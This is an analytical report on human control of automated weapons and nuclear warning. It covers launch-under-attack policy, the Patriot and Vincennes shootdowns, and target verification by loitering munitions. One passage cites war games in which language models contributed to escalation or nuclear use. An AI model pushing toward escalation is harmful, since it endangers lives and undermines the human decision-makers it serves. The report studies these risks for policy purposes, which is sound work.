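The Biden–Xi wording is weak when a leader gives advance permission to a machine. A leader might switch on a system that launches by itself when it detects nuclear explosions, like the automatic version of Perimeter that Soviet engineers proposed. The government could then say that the leader had made the decision by switching it on. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warn that each country has its own understanding of "human control". Some may equate it with a human on the loop, who can only object. Under that reading, even the rejected Soviet plan for a countdown to launch would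 count as human control. The narrow phrase about execution in the American Section 1638 would rule the plan out if the system used AI, because no person would act to carry out the order.

### Launch under attack

Launch under attack is the American form of launch on warning. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu et al., 2023) describes the policy as it stood that year. When sensor data indicate an attack with medium or high confidence, officers alert the White House. The president and advisers then hold an emergency conference to review the options and decide whether to fire. They may decide before anyone has established that the warning is genuine, but the president is free to refuse to launch.

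An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, and planners estimated that the launch sequence for a response needed at least five of those minutes. That leaves at most about 25 minutes for detection by satellites and radars, assessment by operators, the call to the president and the decision.

People act at every stage, so the policy is compatible with all the promises about human control. In the 2022 paper, the three governments also made a promise that is harder to keep, to ensure "a deliberate process allowing leaders sufficient time to gather information". Few people would call the three to seven minutes in Robert Gates's estimate sufficient, but the governments didn't specify how much time would be, so nobody can show that they have broken this promise.

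The United States adopted the posture in 1979, fearing that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy its land-based Minuteman missiles and its command posts. Falcone and colleagues think the fear is out of date. They cite simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survive a first strike. Another analysis they cite found that after a Russian strike, the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target than before, partly because many Russian silos would be empty. They also worry that hackers could hide real missiles from the warning system to shorten the president's decision time, or create false ones to provoke a launch.

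They support "decide under attack", a proposal by Admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD. After a warning, the president could order a delayed strike by some or all of the nuclear forces. The forces would get ready while officers looked for better evidence, such as agreement among more sensors or the impact of a warhead. The president would cancel the strike if the warning turned out to be false, but the forces could still carry it out if the warning was true and the president died.

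This is a standing authorization, and it resembles the Soviet practice of sending a preliminary command and then waiting for explosions. Falcone and colleagues want the order to survive a loss of contact with the president, and they acknowledge the danger. An enemy might fake an attack convincingly on several systems, wait for the president to order the delayed strike, and then cut communications to block the cancellation. They reply that there would be time to find another channel, since a false attack would have destroyed nothing. An order that lapsed unless sensors confirmed a nuclear explosion would be safer still, and closer to the proof their title calls for.

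Waiting for warheads to land as proof of an attack may mean losing missiles in their silos, as well as command posts and the people in them. The simulations suggest that losing missiles matters less than planners feared in 1979, especially with submarines at sea. However, the comparison of warheads and targets concerns a Russian strike, and a combined attack by Russia and China would presumably do more damage. The loss of leaders is the more serious objection. A delayed order helps only if it reaches the forces before the president dies, and somebody there must then judge whether the attack was real, which is the problem Eisenhower's commanders had. Even so, the proposal looks better than the present policy, because the president could usually take back a mistaken order.

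Governments could also make false warnings less likely by telling each other about missile tests. The United States proposed in 2026 that the five NPT nuclear powers notify one another of ballistic missile launches, but they had not agreed by May, according to the Congressional Research Service. In July, China tested a submarine-launched missile after reportedly giving the United States little notice.

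### AI between the sensors and the officer

Public evidence about AI in nuclear warning and command consists mostly of statements of intent. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, spoke of using AI to automate data collection, streamline processing and share data faster with allies. He also called for research into "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024), which reports his remarks, notes that other nuclear powers also describe AI as a way to help people decide faster and with better information. Section 1638 shows that Congress expects some use of AI around early warning. These statements do not establish that any country now lets machine learning choose which missile warnings an officer sees.

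Su and colleagues group the existing and potential uses of AI into strategic warning, targeting and decision support, but they describe nuclear command systems as opaque and different in each country. In China, the term "nuclear command system" refers mainly to software for command and control, while the American definition covers everything from watching for attacks to managing the forces. A government whose definition leaves out warning could therefore add AI to its warning systems and still truthfully say that its nuclear command system had none.

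Much of the rest is speculation, and Saltini and Pan say the same of the whole discussion. Falcone and colleagues open their article with a fictional sergeant at a Colorado warning base in 2028. He has always checked alarms against the raw sensor data, but a new machine-learning system has made the data inaccessible to him, and he has less than two minutes to report. Su and colleagues cite several war games in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, contributed to escalation or nuclear use. These are evidence about how the models behave in war games and do not show that any nuclear command uses such models.

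The fictional sergeant is still a useful test of the promises because his job would satisfy most of them. He is a human who can decline to confirm the warning, and the president decides how to respond. But he can only repeat or doubt the machine's conclusion. If an AI system were placed between the sensors and every display, staff could no longer compare a warning with direct sensor data, which is how NORAD's false alarms were exposed.

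If a filter removes a real missile track, the officer never sees it and can't question it. A ranking system keeps all the data available, but an officer with two minutes will read only the top of the list. In both cases, the officer approves a picture based on what a machine selected. The 2022 promise about "informing" decisions would rule out such a system if nobody controlled the selection. A government might reply that engineers had set the rules and tested them. But that is control over a category of data, much like the base commander's control over a category of drones, while the promise refers to "all actions".

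The officer would also have reasons to trust the system too much. Attacks almost never happen, so a system that reports "no attack" will be right day after day, even if it couldn't detect a real one. Falcone and colleagues expect this record to produce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The rarity of launches also makes the system hard to train. Engineers would have to use simulated attacks based on intelligence about foreign missiles, and a model trained mainly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean type.

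There is still a reasonable case for using AI. Modern sensors produce more data than a few people can read in minutes, and Su and colleagues note that faster processing could give leaders more time to respond. The same system might help a government keep its promise of "sufficient time" while weakening its promise of human control over the information. A government could lessen this conflict by using AI to flag items while also giving officers a separate, unfiltered feed, though someone would need enough time to look at it.

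### A limit on the probability of a mistake

Saltini and Pan would judge safety by the probability of accidental launch rather than by human involvement. They want governments to agree on a maximum probability, for example one in ten million per year, and to show that their systems stay below it with or without AI. They borrow the method from nuclear power regulation. In 1986 the US regulator set a goal of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

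The calculation multiplies the probabilities of a chain of failures. Suppose an AI system falsely reports a missile attack once in ten years, backup systems fail to correct the error one time in a hundred, operators miss it one time in a hundred, and leaders who receive the false report launch one time in a hundred. (These figures are made up.) The annual probability of an accidental launch from this cause is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten million, which equals the proposed limit.

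If the operators instead see only the AI's conclusion and miss its error half the time, the probability rises to one in 200,000, fifty times higher, with the same number of humans in the loop. Both arrangements would satisfy a promise to keep a person in the chain. The strength of the calculation is that it accounts for how often that person catches a mistake.

The weakness of this approach is the lack of data. NORAD's records can give a rough rate for false alarms, and exercises can measure how often operators notice planted errors. But no American president is known to have faced a launch decision on a false warning, so any estimate of how a president would respond would be a guess. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but they think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would reveal how little a promise of human control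 guarantees.

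## Air defence: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and Iran Air Flight 655

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had reported enemy missiles that did not exist, and its crews believed the reports. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members told their captain that it was descending towards them.

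### What happens if the operator does nothing

An air defence radar measures an object's position repeatedly, and a computer joins the measurements into a track, an estimate of the object's path. The computer helps classify the track by its speed, height and direction. The crew can also challenge the object by radio. With Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a ship or ground station sends a signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft answers with a code. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because equipment breaks and crews may not have the right codes.

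The next step is engagement, or firing, for which the rules of engagement provide the standing authorization. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains how the operator's role changes with the system's mode.

| Arrangement | What starts an engagement | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
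| Manual control | The operator, who does most of the work | No shot |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | The operator's approval | No shot |
| Patriot, automatic | The computer | The system fires |
| Patriot, automatic with launchers on standby | The computer, once someone brings a launcher to ready | No shot while launchers are on standby, but a shot once one is ready |

The operator can also abort a Patriot missile in flight.

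An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept missiles at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when a mistaken shot would have been a small worry. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly fighters, where it is much easier to misidentify a target. Hawley also complains that the mode gave operators few points at which they could influence the computer's decisions.

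When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. They used it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to handle each step. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but nothing went badly wrong, and the Army came to trust the automatic mode. It then staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and trained them less. In 1992 Hawley wrote the first version of *The Human Side of Automation*, warning of the risks, but the warning had no effect. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army investigator told him that version had "predicted everything that happened".

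### The Tornado

Patriot's job in 2003 was to shoot down ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the Pentagon independent advice. The crews' permission to fire therefore did not cover the Tornado unless a person or software mistook it for a missile.

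The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, which was still 22 March by the military clock. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on its display that indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at it. The crew sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. It had about one minute to decide whether to engage. The crew fired, and its missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, just after the pilot had begun his descent, killing him and his navigator instantly.

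The rules of engagement permitted fire at anti-radiation missiles, but the Patriot's programmers had set the criteria for what counted as one. The programmers based these criteria on the many types available around the world, which made them so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them and was falsely labelled as a missile. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

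The crew had little to check the label against. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, and it lacked a full picture of the aircraft nearby. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery could send the encrypted challenge, Mode 4, but the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning.

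The inquiry described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from headquarters. The term did not refer to its firing mode, which is uncertain. According to the summary, the crew launched the missile, which suggests semi-automatic operation. But Hawley writes that a precaution introduced after the shootdown let Patriot "remain" in automatic mode, which implies that it was already in that mode. The crew either approved a false label or failed to object to one, and it had the same poor evidence in either mode.

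The Tornado would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited. The inquiry believed the system would then have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a crew that waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may die.

The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including a route planned for the Tornado without taking account of where the Patriots were. US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the failed IFF equipment, found no negligence by the crew and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British explanation is better because IFF equipment will sometimes fail in any war, and the other seven factors help to explain why this failure was fatal.

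### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries keep their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. Hawley says the commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any shot.

On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. According to Central Command's findings, as described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident".

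The officer directing the battle at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes that the officer only wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were still in automatic mode, and only the precautionary standby setting was stopping them from firing, so the system fired once a launcher was ready. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

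The Washington Post reports that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the official summary, which says the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and soldiers violated the proper procedures for doing so. The official summary fits Hawley's account better than the Post's report does.

The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, radioed that he had seen two missiles launch, and he tried to evade them. According to his father, the missiles destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds. It is less clear how long the command centre had to decide, but Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time even to ask a higher headquarters for permission.

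Accounts also differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that the operators mistook White's jet for a missile. Hawley says electromagnetic interference had created a false track where there was nothing. In his account, the interceptor was launched at a supposed ballistic missile, and its own seeker picked up the F/A-18 instead. If he is right, nobody had classified the jet as anything, and a crew checking the track more carefully would have been examining a target that did not exist.

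An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at the command centre because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was a judgment made in hindsight, since the crews had done what they were trained to do. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Trusting the system

The Defense Science Board counted Patriot's defence against missiles as a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none caused damage. The board also identified three weaknesses behind the friendly fire. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited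 heavy missile attacks better than the war in Iraq, where coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged.

These figures show how a system can seem reliable and still be dangerous. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,000. Many flights probably never came within range of a battery, so the error rate for those that did was higher. Patriot engaged only 11 targets, by Hawley's count, so nearly one in five of its engagements hit a friendly aircraft. Operators who saw the system handle ordinary traffic correctly all day had good reason to trust it with that traffic, but much less reason to trust it when it reported a missile.

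Hawley later studied the shootdowns for the Army. A general had asked the laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably. Automation leaves operators with less to do and more to monitor, and after a long run without trouble they come to believe that checking is unnecessary. When something odd happens, they may not work out what is going on in time.

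The Army's training made this worse. It concentrated on certifying crews for duty, and an Army board criticised its "rote drills". A crew that has only practised the standard sequence will carry it out correctly even when the track is false. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Officials could still say the weapon was under "positive human control", but he says that nobody has clearly defined this requirement and that it sometimes meant little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

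Hawley had warned the Army for years, so he had some interest in being proved right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained its crews to trust the system, and laboratory experiments on automation bias are consistent with that finding.

### What changed after 2003

The quickest change came after White's death, when the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the field, barred crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This gave the decision to people with a wider view of the airspace, but it made Patriot nearly useless against ballistic missiles, which could land before an answer came. No more ballistic missiles arrived during the invasion, so the restriction did no harm. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot.

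The Army added checks on decisions to engage. It also began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted the system could be wrong. However, training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved on before they became expert. In tests of new Patriot software, crews kept making the same sort of mistake, particularly when events departed from the script.

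The senior British officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the equipment could fail. These may have been the most useful changes, because a correct IFF response from the Tornado would have prevented the engagement however much the Patriot crew trusted its display.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but neither it nor Hawley wanted to abolish the automatic mode, which crews would still need against a large salvo of missiles. Hawley warns that operators can trust automation too little as well as too much.

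### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. The flight's route passed almost over the ship. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes from witnesses and from the tapes of Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system.

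Standing orders for American forces in the Gulf required crews to identify every track that originated in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", so Flight 655 carried that label from the start. That label depended only on where a flight originated, whereas the "hostile" designation of the 1950s had at least required an officer to judge the particular aircraft. The label did not by itself authorize a shot, because the rules of engagement required positive identification unless an aircraft showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act. But Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that as long as the track might be hostile, the captain had to treat it as he would a fighter.

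A sailor then identified the track as an F-14, a type of fighter Iran had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. He had picked up a single IFF signal with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner sent only an ordinary civilian code, from take-off until the missiles hit it, and the ship received that code. The investigators thought the signal he picked up might have come from a military aircraft on the ground. His equipment did not follow a moving track automatically, so it may still have been pointing at the airfield after the airliner had left. One officer suggested the track might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification.

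Captain Will Rogers of the Vincennes told his superiors that he would fire if the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles. They agreed but told him to warn it first. The ship sent repeated warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies and got no reply. Crowe blamed the airliner's crew for not listening. But the investigators found that the standard American warning did not make clear which aircraft it was addressing, so the pilots might not have realised it was meant for them even if they had heard it.

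Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because the ship had detected none of the radar emissions he would have expected from an attacking fighter. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, a petty officer began to report that it was descending, although the tapes show that it was climbing steadily. He repeated the report whenever he had a chance to speak, and by the end he was shouting. Rogers turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, and two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet.

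The correct height was on the petty officer's console. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation. The petty officer was certain he was watching an F-14 attack, and under stress his mind may have rejected whatever did not fit. He was one of several people who could have caught the error. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had the same readout in front of him but did not look at it. He said he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers was busy with the gunboats and depended on this officer. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show height.

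The two senior reviewers disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the final report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at that height could still have attacked and Rogers also had to consider its course, its radio silence and the battle with the gunboats. Both concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had.

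Crowe makes a fair point about how little time was left, but the label and the alleged descent probably reinforced each other. A possible fighter that seemed to be diving at the ship was far more alarming than an unidentified aircraft climbing slowly along an air corridor. Crist ordered a correction to the rule about tracks from Iran. Crowe recommended finding a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

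### Whether more human control would have helped

The Patriot shootdowns seem to support giving people more control, and the Vincennes case less. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which also published Hawley's account, takes up the second argument. It attributes the destruction of Flight 655 to overloaded commanders and suggests that better automated data processing might have prevented it. It adds that target misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties American forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and that people made most of those mistakes.

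CNAS is probably right about the altitude, since a computer comparing the spoken reports with the radar data would have detected the contradiction at once. Even a small arrow on a screen might have been enough. But that is a case for automating a check on the crew, not the shot. Crowe pointed out that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. If Aegis had fired automatically at everything labelled "unknown assumed enemy", it would have threatened every flight out of Bandar Abbas, however accurately it measured their altitude.

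Rogers's review was genuine. He had the authority to refuse, no missile would have been fired unless he acted, and he had already held back once, at 20 miles. The evidence that could have changed his mind was on the ship, but he still made the wrong decision about this aircraft. Human review establishes that a person made the decision, which matters for law and responsibility, but it does not guarantee that the decision is correct.

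Adding reviewers would not necessarily have helped either. Two Patriot batteries and a command centre agreed that they were tracking a missile, when the track was either White's jet or nothing at all. On the Vincennes, three other people supported the petty officer's belief that the airliner was descending, though investigators could not tell whether they had reached it independently. In both cases people gained confidence from one another's reports. NORAD's officers had done better in 1979 and 1980 by checking separate sensor data. The Vincennes had data that could have provided a similar check, but the people advising Rogers did not look at them.

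Three shootdowns cannot show whether people or machines make fewer mistakes. They are well documented because people died, and nobody has a comparable record of the times when an operator rejected a false track, or when an operator was about to make a mistake and the computer was right.

The two kinds of error can also occur together. On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports on the Navy's investigation. The ship's IFF equipment and its data link with other forces had been failing for weeks, but the crew believed both were working. Observers on board also thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. The crew mistook at least one of the jets for an anti-ship missile like those Houthi forces in Yemen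 had been firing at the fleet.

After the first missile, a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The watch officer did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes later.

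## Weapons sent to find a category of target

Unlike Patriot and Aegis, which engage objects that approach them, some weapons fly out and search for a target. An operator chooses an area and a description of what to hit, and the weapon attacks whatever it finds there that fits. At launch the operator does not know which object, if any, the weapon will strike. Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can finish the legal checks on such an attack before launch. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than ten years without agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

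### Searching for radars

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to dive on. Israel Aerospace Industries builds it to destroy air defence radars. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, uses it as one of two worked examples. (Aurel Sari is a professor of international law at the University of Exeter.) An attack goes like this:

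1. Before launch, the operators program a loitering area and load a library of signatures, the signal patterns that distinguish one model of radar from another.
2. The Harpy flies to the area and circles, listening for radar emissions.
3. When it picks one up, it compares the signal with the library.
4. If the signal matches, the Harpy dives at the source. Nobody confirms the target.
5. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

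The Harpy can search for two and a half hours, and operators can launch it without knowing where any radar is. The American HARM missile also homes in on radar, but a crew normally fires it at a radar they have already found. Its flight is short, so it has little time to find its target. Sari also distinguishes the Harpy from a landmine, which stays still until somebody sets it off.

Before launch, people decide that hostile air defence radars are lawful targets, which signatures count as hostile, and how close a match has to be. The Harpy then detects whether such a radar is present and selects which one to hit. It has fuel for only a few hours, so the approval is at most a few hours old when the weapon strikes.

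If a radar signature in a Harpy's library is too broad, as Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were, the Harpy could attack the wrong transmitter, and the officer who launched it would probably have no way to notice.

### Recognizing a target by its image

The SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael, can recognize targets with a camera. Its software uses deep learning, which means it learns distinguishing features from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. The software learns what a type of target looks like before a strike, and near the target area it compares the camera's picture with what it learned.

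In standard use, the SPICE-250 leaves more to people than the Harpy does. The pilot chooses a type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb. It is less clear what should happen if a bomb cannot find that target. Rafael said in 2019 that whether it could hit something else depended on the customer's policy and rules of engagement, and that an upgrade might add automatic selection of a second target. An air force with that upgrade could change its rules so that approval of one target also covered others of the same type.

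Sari's second example assumes this wider use. He imagines a weapon like the SPICE-250 searching an area for mobile air defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows. It detects and classifies objects, ranks those that qualify and divides its attack among them. It then tracks each chosen object until it strikes. The SPICE-250 is a real weapon, but Sari does not claim that anyone has used it this way.

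The Harpy has the easier recognition problem. An air defence radar is a lawful target because it helps to shoot down aircraft, and it has to transmit to do that. The Harpy detects this transmission, so its evidence is closely tied to the reason for the attack. The signal also shows that the radar is working at that moment.

Appearance is a less reliable guide. A lorry carrying pipes can look like a rocket launcher, and a launcher looks much the same after its crew has abandoned it or a museum has acquired it. Sari calls the features the software learns proxies, because they stand in for the legally relevant facts. With deep learning, even the engineers may struggle to say which features the software relies on. The weapon must also keep tracking the right vehicle from detection to impact, perhaps while similar vehicles drive past.

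A radar signal is good evidence of what the target is, but it too has limits. If both sides own the same model of radar, its signature does not reveal whose it is. A seeker that detects radar signals will also miss a bus parked beside the radar, so the signal gives no information about who else the explosion might kill.

### The duty to verify a target

The main legal rule here comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which also binds states outside that treaty as customary law. People who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that what they are attacking is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four parts:

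1. Gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings.
2. Assessing how reliable that information is.
3. Legal characterization, which means deciding whether a thing of this kind, in these circumstances, is a lawful target.
4. Individuation, which means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one to which the earlier findings apply.

In a planned strike on a known building, different people do these jobs. NATO staff collect intelligence in a target folder, and others check its accuracy and sources. During validation, reviewers then consider whether the target is lawful. Just before firing, a crew confirms that the building in front of them is the one in the folder. The table compares this process with Sari's two examples.

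| Part of the duty | Planned strike on a known target | Harpy | SPICE-250 searching an area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Intelligence staff | Operators supply the library, and the weapon detects signals | Operators supply target profiles, and the weapon detects objects |
| Assessing reliability | Staff who check the intelligence | Operators set the required match, and the weapon tests each signal | Operators set the required match, and the weapon tests each object's appearance |
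| Legal characterization | Reviewers and the commander | Operators, completed before launch | Operators, completed before launch |
| Identifying the individual target | The crew, just before firing | The weapon | The weapon, which also ranks and tracks targets |

In both of Sari's examples, legal characterization is the only step that the operators complete before launch. Even that is less certain for the SPICE-250, because if its software adjusted its own target profiles or standard for a match, it would be partly changing the operators' legal decision instead of applying it.

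Sari argues that the duty concerns the particular object. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not show that a shape on a sensor is a launcher rather than a lorry. International appeal judges reasoned similarly in the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general who tried to defend attacks during the siege of Sarajevo by pointing to the character of the zones where they took place. The judges rejected this defence and required a case-by-case assessment.

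The duty also continues until the attack. Britain's military manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit moves elsewhere. The Danish and Norwegian manuals also warn that putting a target on an approved list is not enough.

The law does not set a numerical level of certainty that a target is lawful, and countries describe the standard differently. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires a good-faith belief and rules out speculation. A weapon that matches signals or pictures needs a more exact standard, so somebody has to turn one of these phrases into a score.

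Sari thinks the right level of certainty for an attack depends on its military value and the danger of a mistake. A soldier can demand better evidence near a village than in an empty desert, but a preset score stays the same in both places unless the operators change it for each mission.

### Whether the duty can end at launch

The ICRC wants users to judge every possible strike at activation because it holds that people cannot delegate legal decisions to a machine. According to Sari, the ICRC expects the person activating the weapon to ensure that whatever the weapon selects will be a military objective when it is struck, taking into account reasonably foreseeable changes.

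The ICRC lets machines do technical tasks, but Sari doubts that anyone can separate these from legal ones. He reasons that a weapon comparing a signal with its library is gathering information and testing whether that information is reliable, and both are parts of the legal duty. He also argues that at activation there is no particular object to assess. The operator can approve the category, but the duty cannot be met until the weapon has found something.

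Sari argues that if the law requires a person to assess the individual target, every weapon that finds its own target is unlawful, because no person can make that assessment. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most governments do not. The alternative is to let machines carry out some of the legal duty. Sari prefers this because the rule makes people responsible for verification without specifying the tools they must use.

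He still thinks the law normally requires people to check a target themselves if they feasibly can and would do it more reliably than the machine. But he would let a weapon handle all four parts if a human check would eliminate almost all the military advantage, the weapon could meet the required standard, and the military benefit outweighed the likely harm to civilians.

Sari is persuasive about the difference between a category and an object, but he underestimates what an operator can know in advance. Suppose good intelligence shows that only one enemy battery uses a certain radar, and that no one else will operate that model in a stretch of desert for the next two hours. The operator then has grounds to believe that any radar the Harpy matches there in that time will be a lawful target. Those grounds weaken if the Harpy may search a whole province over a week, because somebody may have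 captured the radar or moved it next to a clinic by then.

The ICRC's proposed limits on area, duration and type of target make practical sense because they describe the conditions in which a judgement made in advance could be well founded. The ICRC notes that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It worries that armed forces are loosening these constraints.

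The ICRC has asked governments to restrict these weapons to military objectives "by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves, such as warships. Both of Sari's examples, the radar and the self-propelled gun, would pass that test. They differ in how reliably the weapon can recognize them, so a rule about types of target would also need a rule about recognition.

Both sides have more trouble with proportionality, the rule against attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. That comparison requires knowing where the target is and what is around it. Sari sees three ways to comply. The weapon could send its data to a person, which would slow the attack. It could make the assessment itself, which he considers beyond current AI. Or it could break off at any sign of civilians or civilian property, which would make it much less useful.

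People are the hardest targets to approve in advance, because they can surrender or be wounded. A target profile that fits a retreating soldier could easily fit one who is trying to surrender. The ICRC (2026) warns that weapons designed to target people would endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, and that police might later use such weapons. In 2021, a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones with a "fire, forget and find" capability had been used against retreating forces in Libya in 2020. Sari points out that the report does not establish that the drones carried out the whole selection process themselves.

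### Judgement through design and limits

The most favourable account of advance permission treats human control as a series of decisions made by different people. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes three groups. Designers choose the training data, the software and what the screen shows. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon at all, and set the area, period and permitted targets. Operators can guide, watch and stop the weapon.

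The article argues that the operators may have the least control of the three, because they get tired, trust the machine too much, and may have to act faster than a person can think. The limits a commander sets can matter more than "last-minute interventions". The Tornado shootdown supports this, since the people who wrote Patriot's criteria had far more time to get them right than the crew had to question the result.

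Another advantage of making decisions early is that other people have time to review them, which they don't when an operator decides in ten seconds. Engineers can run a recognition system on thousands of recorded signals and count its mistakes. A lawyer can read the list of permitted targets and object to one of them.

Tests cover only the situations that testers anticipated. Just Security concedes that no testing programme can predict every outcome, particularly against an enemy who adapts, and that commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform. For example, an enemy who learns which signals attract a Harpy can put a decoy transmitter in a residential street.

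Spreading judgement across many people creates another difficulty. The engineer who picks the training pictures is not thinking about a particular lorry, and the commander who approves the search area may never see the pictures. Each may have worked carefully, yet nobody has considered whether the two decisions fit together. The article proposes requiring governments to specify who exercises judgement, when and where. This would help only if somebody also has the job of comparing the weapon's tested limits with the conditions of the mission.

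### What the Pentagon requires

American policy follows this approach. When the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, it kept the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". American officials have said at the UN talks that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that the right level depends on the weapon and its use. A commander can meet the requirement by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand.

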